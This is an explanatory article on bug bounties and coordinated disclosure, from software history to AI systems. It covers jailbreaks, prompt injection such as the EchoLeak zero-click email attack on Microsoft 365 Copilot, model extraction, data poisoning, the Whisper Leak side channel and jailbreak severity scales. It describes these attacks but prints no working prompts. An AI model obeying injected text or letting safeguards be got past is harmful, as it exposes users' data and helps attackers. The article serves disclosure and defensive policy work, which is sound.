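# Bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure for AI systems, and the case for public funding

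## How software flaws came to be reported and paid for

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting security weaknesses in a product to the people who can fix them and, eventually, to the public. A bug bounty adds a cash reward for valid reports. Both practices developed for ordinary software, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted them for products that can fail in more ways. A chatbot may leak its users' data, as any web service may, but someone may also persuade it to ignore the limits its developers set. Some AI companies pay for reports of such failures, some accept them without paying, and some do neither, which raises the question of whether governments should pay instead.

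A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property of a system, such as the secrecy of its users' data. "Flaw" is a broader term for any condition or behaviour that breaks a system's safety, security or use policy, with or without an attacker. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) traces the usual course of a software vulnerability. A programmer introduces a mistake, somebody notices it later, and the vendor (the company that sells the product) writes a patch. An exploit is the code or technique that turns a weakness into an attack, and it is called a zero-day exploit if an attacker uses it before the vendor has released a patch.

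Someone who finds a vulnerability has roughly three choices. They can keep it private, to use or sell. They can publish it immediately, so that users, the vendor and attackers all learn of it at the same time. Or they can tell the vendor first and publish after a fix or an agreed period of silence, called an embargo. This third choice is known as coordinated disclosure or responsible disclosure.

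### The quarrel over publication

Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the argument about publishing weaknesses to an 1853 treatise on the construction of locks. In computing, the Morris worm of 1988 led to the creation of institutions for handling disclosure. A Cornell graduate student released this self-spreading program, which infected several thousand machines through known vulnerabilities and weak passwords. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) was set up the same year, in direct reaction to the worm according to O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process*, and runs on US federal money. Public funding has therefore supported disclosure in computing almost from the start, though at first it paid for passing reports along rather than for finding flaws.

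Over the following decade, vendors and advocates of "full disclosure" became more firmly opposed. Vendors wanted finders to stay silent until a fix was ready, however long that took. Advocates of full disclosure wanted everything published at once, often with working attack code, because they believed vendors would not act otherwise and attackers might already know about the flaws. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts much of this argument, acknowledging that finders often feel going public is the only way to make a vendor act when there is no responsible route to publication.

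CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told readers of Bugtraq, a mailing list on software vulnerabilities, that the centre would now publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would still not publish attack code (ZDNet UK, *CERT to disclose software flaws*, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting for the vendor only helped criminals, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also doubted that any policy could satisfy both camps.

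CERT/CC still applies its 45-day rule, but the deadline is flexible. It publishes sooner if attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC says that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet and that a shorter limit would not produce faster repairs. It forwards each report to the affected vendors, but it may decline cases that are minor or to which it can add little. It is the closest thing software has to a clearinghouse, an independent body that receives reports, grades them and passes them to every affected company.

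The best-known deadline today is longer. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later; if not, it publishes when the deadline expires, unless the vendor commits to a fix within a further 14 days. For vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors set the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. (The team reserves the name "coordinated disclosure" for that older arrangement. The broader usage, in which a fixed deadline also counts, is the one in CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*.)

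Google Project Zero's own figures support its 90-day deadline. By late July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under the deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. About one fix in eight has needed the 14-day extension introduced in February 2015. But some of this success may put other finders at a disadvantage, since Project Zero acknowledges that certain vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. An individual researcher without a well-known employer cannot count on the same response.

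Silence during the embargo also has a drawback, because companies that build on the affected product do not know a repair is coming. In July 2025 the team therefore began a trial (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of each report, it publishes the names of the vendor and product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical detail. The 3 November 2026 edition of the resulting list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, included six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Android or Google's Pixel phones.

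### Common rules and common names

Two international standards cover how vendors handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 first appeared in 2014, and the current edition, ISO/IEC (2018), gives guidance on receiving reports and telling users about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111, whose current edition is ISO/IEC (2019), covers how vendors investigate and repair flaws between those two steps. Both standards are voluntary, and 29147 is meant for vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure".

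Coordination also requires a shared name for each vulnerability. In the 1990s, ten security products might use ten different names for the same weakness. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research corporation, proposed a shared list in January 1999. The list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Each entry gives one vulnerability a single identifier that scanners, advisories and patch notes can all cite. MITRE shares the work of assigning identifiers with other organisations, and by 2024 more than 400 organisations in 40 countries were producing records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*.

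The CVE list has grown so fast that it is under strain. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, counted over 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026, and IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) gave a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, with AI-assisted research driving much of the growth. One specialist complained to Starks that a growing share of new entries lack any machine-readable identifier for the affected software, so a company's tools cannot check whether those entries apply to it. The programme also depends on a single funder, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose contract for it nearly lapsed in 2025 before a last-minute extension.

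### Adding money

A vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) is a published channel and set of rules for receiving unpaid reports of software flaws. A bug bounty works the same way but pays for valid reports. The two are easy to confuse because many companies run both, paying for reports on some products and accepting unpaid reports on the rest.

Netscape, maker of the leading web browser of the day, announced its "Bugs Bounty" in October 1995 for test versions of Navigator 2.0. The rules survive in *Bugs Bounty*, a sardonic message to a mailing list by an anonymous poster (1995). Netscape would give $1,000 to the first person to report a severe security bug that it could reproduce, and an item from the company's shop for a lesser security bug. People who found severe bugs unrelated to security would enter a draw for mugs and polo shirts. The poster calculated that $1,000 would buy about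 sixteen Netscape shares, and pointed out that Netscape alone decided which bugs were severe.

Bounty money sometimes came from outside the vendor. In August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, offered $500 for each critical security bug, with starting funds from Linspire, a Linux company, and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth (Mozilla, 2004). Within weeks more than 400 supporters had added over $10,000, and one of the first winners had given his reward back to the fund (Mozilla, 2004). The program is a modest precedent for third-party funding, because people who depended on a free product, rather than its maker, financed the bounties.

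Large technology companies followed around 2010. *Uprising in the Valley* (Fisher, 2021) collects participants' recollections, which do not always agree. Chris Evans, who led security for Google's Chrome browser, puts Google's start in 2010, while Alex Rice, then at Facebook, remembers 2011. Rice recalls that Facebook had hired outside testers to attack its site every week for a year, and that the 52 tests found about 80 vulnerabilities. Confident that few remained, he says, the company opened a bounty on a Friday and had some 300 confirmed vulnerabilities by Monday morning.

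Microsoft took longer to start paying for bug reports. In 2008 one of its executives said publicly that the company would never pay for vulnerability information while he worked there. Google then began paying for certain Windows vulnerabilities because attackers could combine them with weaknesses in Chrome. Katie Moussouris of Microsoft returned from leave to find a $5,000 reward for one of them on Google's site. Microsoft eventually started its own bounties, though not at first for Windows. Moussouris later moved $100,000 of her bounty budget into the Internet Bug Bounty, a jointly sponsored fund, partly so that Google would stop paying for Microsoft's bugs.

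Smaller companies hesitated for mostly practical reasons. Casey Ellis asked his security-testing clients in Melbourne why they did not invite the internet to attack them. According to Fisher, they said they did not trust hackers, could not hold a conversation with the whole internet, might not be able to fix everything that turned up, and did not know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Ellis founded Bugcrowd in 2012 to handle those problems for them. HackerOne had a similar origin. Rice's co-founders were Dutch testers who had found a vulnerability in each of a hundred Silicon Valley technology companies and had mostly failed to get anyone to listen.

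Both firms are bounty platforms, which host programmes for many clients, take in the reports and triage them by checking each for validity, novelty and severity. Usually only the first person to report a given vulnerability gets paid, so Zrahia likens the arrangement to a tournament. *Bounty Everything*, for which Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers about their working lives, is more critical, describing it as piecework in which hackers risk weeks of work that earn nothing and terms vary greatly from one company to the next.

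Payment also helped protect people who reported flaws. Companies had threatened and sued people who sent unsolicited reports. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher, argued that with a bounty, the company invites reports, states their scope and enters into something like a contract. A company can give some of the same protection without paying, through a safe harbour, which is a promise, by a company or in law, not to punish good-faith research that follows stated rules. Facebook drafted its unpaid disclosure policy for this purpose, with help from a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

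### Who else is buying

Bounty programs compete with other buyers for vulnerabilities. Zrahia, following earlier researchers, divides this trade into three markets. In the white market, which includes bounties, the sale is legal, buyer and seller know each other's identity, and the vendor gets the chance to fix the product. In the black market, criminals buy exploits along with stolen data and attack services. In the grey market, the sale is legal but anonymous, and the buyer may want the vulnerability for an attack, in which case the vendor never learns of it.

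An unknown vulnerability in an important product can fetch six figures or more on both the white and the black market. Once the vendor releases a patch, the details become public and the white-market price drops to zero, but the exploit keeps some value on the black market as long as enough people have not installed the patch. Because a vulnerability is information, several parties can hold and use it at the same time, so a vendor that pays a finder cannot be sure that nobody else has it. One early objection to bounties was that finders might sell to criminals. Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering at Mozilla, replied that "they can do all that anyway."

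### What is different about an AI system

An AI product, such as an assistant that reads and answers a company's email, has several parts. The model is the trained network that turns an input, usually text, into an output. The safeguards include training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests and separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. The application is the ordinary software that holds accounts, stores conversations and gives the model its standing instructions. Connected tools, here the mailbox and perhaps a web browser, turn the model's output into actions. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the organisation that runs the product for users, on its own model or someone else's. The term "vendor" covers both developers and operators.

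Any of these parts can fail, and the application can fail in all the ways that software always has. Four kinds of attack are more particular to AI:

- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block; a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.
- Prompt injection is text planted by a third party, for instance in an incoming email, that an AI system reads and wrongly obeys.
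- Model extraction is the copying of a model's behaviour or inner parameters by someone who has only been able to send it queries.
- Data poisoning is the corruption of the material a model learns from, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

Researchers had demonstrated attacks on machine-learning systems well before chatbots became common. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, described a team that fooled three image-recognition systems by changing one pixel per picture, and warned that an exploit developed on one model may work on several others. Someone who finds such a flaw may have to notify several companies at once. This problem is familiar in software and is one reason bodies such as CERT/CC exist.

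Dempsey regarded AI models as software and wanted existing disclosure policies to cover them. He also wanted those policies to name AI for the time being, because many people would otherwise not realise it was included. Companies and researchers still dispute which AI flaws such policies should cover, but some of these flaws can take less work to exploit than a typical software bug. Google Project Zero defends publishing unpatched bugs partly because, it says, an attacker must still do substantial engineering to turn a typical report into a working attack. But a jailbreak written in ordinary language may need none, since anyone who reads it can type it in.

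## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

The dispute over which AI flaws belong in a disclosure policy starts from a definition written for software. Under the CVE programme's definition, exploiting a vulnerability has "a negative impact on the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a component. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody alters data or functions without permission, and availability means that the service keeps running. Some AI failures easily meet this definition, but Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many complaints about AI, such as reports of bias, may not.

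### Leaked mail, a jailbreak and a wrong answer

If a stranger uses prompt injection to make an email assistant hand over its user's private correspondence, that is a breach of confidentiality. The harm to the user is the same whether the weakness lies in the code or in what the model learned. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has already received CVE identifiers for weaknesses of this kind, according to Cattell and colleagues. Prompt injection may achieve little against a basic chatbot with no access to mail or a calendar.

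A jailbreak that a user performs in their own chatbot session is harder to classify as a vulnerability, because the attacker and the account holder are the same person, no one else's data has been exposed, and the service still runs. Google's (2023) criteria for AI bug reports put such jailbreaks out of scope. The company explained a year later, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, that it did so partly because the effect on users is hard to assess when only the attacker's own session changes.

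The people a safeguard protects are often not users of the product, such as the target of a cyberattack that the model helps to plan. Security means protecting a system and its users against an adversary, while safety means preventing the system from harming anyone, whether or not an adversary is involved. A jailbreak concerns both, because an adversary defeats a control and someone outside the product may be harmed as a result. The US government treated a jailbreak as a security matter in June 2026. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a new model from the developer Anthropic. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public.

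A false or biased answer may involve no attacker. Everyone expects a trained model to make some mistakes, and Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter to explain how this changes the value of a report. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed spam message, and even thousands may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A report of an easy method for getting any message past the filter is much more useful, since the vendor may have to change how the product works. Some errors, though, are so serious that even one is unacceptable.

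Bias is particularly hard to prove because it usually shows only across many answers. Carefully chosen examples can make a fair model look unfair. A vendor can also dismiss a real problem by claiming that it falls within the system's normal error rate, and outsiders may have no data to check that claim.

### Ordinary vulnerabilities or a new kind

On one view, only the outcome matters, so a failure that exposes data or lets an attacker act as someone else is an ordinary vulnerability, whatever technology produced it. Dempsey, who wanted existing disclosure policies to cover AI, cites Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci, who argued to the US standards agency, NIST, that policymakers should treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks unless someone proves otherwise. This approach is appealing because the security teams, deadlines and identifiers already exist.

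Cattell and colleagues think that learned behaviour needs its own rules. A model has no clear line between a normal state and an exploited one, and nobody can fully explain why it gave a particular output. Repairing it may mean retraining it or redefining its purpose. Most consumer models also run on the vendor's servers, and users cannot see which version they are using, so a finder may be unable to reproduce a problem after the vendor changes something.

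Early cases were also handled inconsistently. A weakness that let attackers build a copy of a model used by Proofpoint, a security company, got a CVE identifier. A vulnerability that Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's malware detector got an advisory from CERT but no CVE identifier.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, since whether a report matters can depend on the outcome even if the way to check and fix the flaw depends on the technology. Prompt injection exploits the same learned, probabilistic behaviour as a jailbreak. Yet OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of injections that hijack a user's agent (an AI system that acts on the user's behalf), and Google accepted reports of injections that secretly changed a victim's account. Unpredictable behaviour therefore cannot be the whole reason for rejecting jailbreak reports.

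### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system for everything the software definition leaves out. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This is narrower than the general sense of "flaw" because it depends on what the vendor has promised in an extended model card, a public document describing the model. Under "intent", the vendor states the system's purpose and, where possible, measurable targets, such as a malware detector wrongly flagging no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Under "scope", it lists known problems that it has no intention or ability to fix within a year.

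A finder submits one or more inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced, and argues that these outputs contradict the card. The vendor first checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour breaches the card. It may reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the samples are unrepresentative. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data the vendor will not show the finder. If the report succeeds, an automatic system keeps the samples and runs them against later versions, because a flaw fixed in one version can return in the next.

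This procedure handles the biased answer much better than a security team could, because it gives both sides a standard and someone to apply it. Its weak point is the card, because a vendor that promises little there is responsible for few flaws. One example scope statement from Cattell and colleagues describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections are out of scope. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it becomes widespread, even if the vendor never planned for it. However, they don't set a threshold for "widespread", and vendors would still have to agree to the panel's authority.

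### Can anyone fix a model flaw?

OpenAI says it excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its security bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directs such reports to a separate form. Google similarly suggests that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks and that eliminating them may be infeasible. It adds that a bounty which pays only the first reporter needs a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same, and such a rule is hard to write. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say the remedy is long-term safety training across the whole model. They want users to report content problems through a feedback function inside the product, because it records the model version and the context.

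*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a company could instead block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a single example. For each of six known strategies, the researchers had a language model make 1,000 attempts at writing variations on the example. They used these variations and a set of harmless queries to retrain a classifier that screens inputs before the main model answers. Averaged over three models, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered versions not used in training.

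The filter refused only slightly more harmless queries than before. This result probably looks better than it would in real use, because the harmless queries used in training and testing came from the same collection. The researchers also fixed the altered versions in advance, whereas a live attacker would study the new filter and adapt. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which protects its own models with classifiers.

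Even so, the reductions are large. An attack that had worked half the time would afterwards work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3% if altered. This is a useful repair, but retraining a filter only lowers the odds of getting through, whereas a software patch normally closes the reported hole. A persistent attacker could keep trying the altered version until it worked.

Recent events also suggest that repairs need not be slow. After the Fable 5 report, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the reported behaviour, and the model was back in service within weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute Google's position in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods can block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But he and Barton-Cooper also report that research by one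 of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, which gives some support to Google's point about numbers.

Other software also has a large supply of bugs, however. Nobody expects to remove every vulnerability from a large program, and vendors still pay for them one at a time. Research on classes of jailbreak suggests that a company could treat two jailbreaks as duplicates if a filter trained on the first already blocks the second. In 2024 Google said it would give researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and identify duplicates.

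A report may be useful even when no fix is available. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that a developer could use it to design safeguards for later models, or to decide that a model is too risky to keep in service. OpenAI's security and safety bounties both exclude jailbreaks, but the company occasionally runs private campaigns for jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information. The "cannot be patched" argument is a fair objection to paying a fixed rate for every odd output, but a much weaker reason to refuse reports of dangerous jailbreaks.

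### How often an attack has to work

A typical software exploit can be repeated on the same version of the program, but a model may respond differently to the same input on each attempt. Google says that when its staff cannot reproduce a report, they do not know whether they made a mistake, the finder did, or the behaviour just appears about once in a hundred attempts. If a behaviour occurs 1% of the time, a tester has a 37% chance of missing it in 100 attempts (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37) and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

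OpenAI's safety bounty deals with the problem by requiring hijacks of a user's agent by a third party's text to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't specify the number of trials, although that number makes a great difference.

If a finder runs five trials and three succeed, the observed rate is 60%, which is above the threshold. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more successes in five would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about equally rare. With 60 successes in 100 trials, the observed rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%.

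Small samples can cause errors in both directions. An attack with a true success rate of 30% will succeed at least three times in about 16% of five-trial tests, and so appear to qualify. An attack with a true success rate of 60% will succeed fewer than three times in about 32% of such tests, and the company may wrongly reject it.

The same arithmetic applies after a repair. Suppose the company changes its filter, repeats the attack 100 times and sees no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the test is good evidence against any rate higher than 3% but cannot exclude a lower one. A planted message that reached 10,000 assistants could still leak the mail of up to 300 people. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

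These calculations assume that trials are independent and run under the same conditions. But Google finds that closely related models respond differently, and that a problem can disappear and come back as the model's tuning changes. A good report therefore needs the model version, the settings, the full conversation, and the number of successes and failures. OpenAI's threshold keeps its staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger on its own, because an attacker who can send one message to thousands of people can do harm even if it works less than half the time.

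### Grading severity

Ordinary software has a shared standard for rating vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a numerical severity score. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model extraction. The scores hardly varied between types of attack, which suggests that these systems miss much of what makes one attack worse than another. However, the study combined ratings from three language models, and this may explain some of the similarity. *Beyond CVSS*, a post by the bounty platform Intigriti, lists "outcome severity versus bypass elegance" as one of the challenges in scoring safety findings.

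AI companies have written their own scales. Microsoft (2023) added AI categories to its severity ratings to give its engineers and outside researchers a common framework. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* graded reports by impact and probability. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The three scales treat the cases above very differently.

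| Case | Microsoft | Google | Anthropic (CJS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction leaks a user's mail | Critical, or Important if the victim has to click | Graded by impact and probability | Not covered |
| Jailbreak in the user's own session | Content issue, assessed separately | Out of scope | CJS-0 to CJS-4 if it could aid a cyberattack |
| False or biased answer, no attacker | Content issue, assessed separately | Out of scope | Not covered |

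Microsoft grades vulnerabilities mainly by their consequences, but also considers how easy the attack is. Copying a confidential model is Critical, for example, while extracting the operator's standing instructions is out of scope. If planted text merely changes what a model tells a user, Microsoft treats it as a content issue, but if an attacker causes the same false statement by poisoning the training data, the flaw is Critical. Some difference is justified because poisoned data can affect everyone who uses the model, but the distinction is hard to defend in every case, since a person who acts on the false statement may come to the same harm either way.

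Google's grid rates impact and probability as high, medium or low. Impact depends on possible privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and on how many users are at risk. Probability is a judgement based on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on whether the victim is likely to notice. The probability rating has no set way to account for how often the model obeys the attacker.

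Google moved AI reports to a separate programme in October 2025. Its top category, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security effect. TechRadar lists prompt injection as covered, while SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it as excluded. The confusion is understandable because the programme rewards outcomes, and prompt injection is a technique whose outcomes range from leaking private data to making a chatbot say something silly.

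The CJS scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
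- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A finding with no capability gain is rated CJS-0. For any other finding, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak yields one exceptionally dangerous output, if it is more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings, or if no repair is likely soon. Under the CJS draft, a jailbreak can therefore be rated more serious because it is hard to repair, whereas OpenAI argues that model flaws are a poor fit for a bounty because nobody can fix them directly.

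The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it is measured. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. Google and OpenAI apply a similar test when they exclude harmful results that other tools or a search engine would already provide. This test makes sense for a single product, but if several companies' models give the same dangerous help, each company can cite the others as proof that a jailbreak of its own model adds little. Anthropic made this kind of comparison after the Fable 5 incident, when it reported that every model it tested could match Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability.

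The discoverability axis could also create a bad incentive. A technique scores zero on this axis if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score if it is already public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if a company ever tied payments to the total score, a finder who kept a technique confidential could earn less than one who had published it.

The draft has support beyond Anthropic. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as collaborators, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft and want similar work on other catastrophic risks. Their main complaint is that developers often score reports themselves, using rubrics that outsiders cannot see. Developers also have a reason to score reports low, because admitting to a successful universal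 jailbreak damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

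## How a report gets from the finder to a fix

Reports about AI systems go through the same stages as reports about other software. Someone finds a flaw, decides whom to tell and sends the evidence. The company triages the report and works on a fix while the finder stays quiet, and then one or both publish. With AI, a report can get lost or stall at more points.

The sequence worked fairly well for EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An attacker could have used prompt injection to extract confidential data from it by sending the user an email, without the user clicking on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives the main dates, most of them from Adir Gruss, co-founder of Aim Security, the startup that found the flaw.

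| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the vulnerability and reports it to the Microsoft Security Response Center |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further security problems around the same vulnerability |
| 11 June | With the fix complete, Microsoft issues an advisory and Aim publishes its findings |

Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had put most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence any had been attacked. He still thought five months was very long for a report of this kind. Aim had advantages that many finders lack. It could spend about three months studying Copilot, the product had one obvious owner with an established security team, and everyone considers leaked data a vulnerability.

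### Finding the flaw and deciding whom to tell

Someone testing a commercial AI product from outside usually sees only its inputs and outputs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says vulnerabilities in machine learning are often harder to pinpoint than those in other software, because data rather than a programmer's logic shapes a model. They can still be easy to exploit, so a finder may have a reliable way to cause harm without knowing which part of the system is responsible.

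This makes it harder to choose who should receive a report, since the operator of a product may not control the model inside it. People can use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another firm's product, such as the coding tool Cursor. If Claude behaves dangerously inside Cursor, the cause might be the model, Cursor's instructions or the tools Cursor connects to it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about how to report AI flaws. Academics among them pointed out that a finder may be unable to tell whether training data or an operator's instructions caused a problem, especially in a closed system.

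An operator can act quickly on the parts it controls, such as by disconnecting a tool or filtering incoming text, but it cannot retrain another company's model. The developer can, but retraining may take much longer, and the developer may not know what each operator has connected to the model. It is usually sensible to tell both, because telling only the operator may leave every other product on that model exposed, and telling only the developer leaves the operator's users waiting. But the finder has to know who both companies are, and Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies often build such models into prominent products without the public knowing in advance.

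A flaw may also affect several competing developers at once. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from outward signs of a system's activity. In June 2025 the researchers began notifying 28 providers of language models. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, after rating the risk as moderate. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. The researchers had worked with Microsoft's Security Response Center to notify vendors, so a lone finder would probably have done worse.

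Companies could spare finders this work by warning each other, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them all. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of its use made public, since outsiders cannot tell whether a report to one member reaches the others.

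### One form for many recipients

For now, a finder who wants to alert several companies has to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures, and found five recurring problems:

- Channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know about those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.
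- Scope is often unclear, and organisations classify flaws and harms in incompatible ways. At OpenAI, more than one channel may cover the same type of flaw.
- Forms collect different information and often omit what the recipient needs. To repair a flaw, a developer needs to know the model's version and how the finder reached it, but most forms have a set field only for the model's name.
- Recipients do not pass reports on reliably. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but no common machine-readable format exists for doing so.
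- Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess. Someone who reports that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material could commit an offence by attaching an example.

The researchers looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so their counts leave out channels that opened later.

*In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, including some of the same people, had already called for a common system. Longpre and Appel summarise its recommendations. Finders would use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the report would also include how often the bad output occurs. Companies would set up dedicated programmes that cover safety as well as security, pay "flaw bounties" and offer safe harbour. Finders could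 stay anonymous and still discuss the flaw with the company while it worked on a repair.

The 2025 paper also proposes a clearinghouse, called a Disclosure Coordination Center. Depending on the flaw, it would send a report to suppliers of training data, developers, sites that host models, app makers or government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the publication date and consider requests for more time.

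FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built after their comparison, does some of this routing without a new institution. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw in any company's system. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question blocks the submission and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine the report's type (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which further questions appear. An attacker could have used EchoLeak, but apparently nobody did, so it would presumably have counted as a vulnerability.

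The reporter then names the affected systems and describes the flaw, and the software produces a file that other organisations' computers can read. The software suggests recipients based on the models named and the type of flaw. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or have the software send it to whichever they choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. With a flaw like Whisper Leak, a finder could in principle write one report instead of up to 28. By default the system keeps no copy, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

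The experts disagreed most about how much a form should ask. Finders wanted few required questions, since long forms put people off, while the companies and coordinators that receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI requires only six fields but has optional ones for people who can say more. Existing forms vary widely:

| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
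|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, vulnerability disclosure | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE, attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

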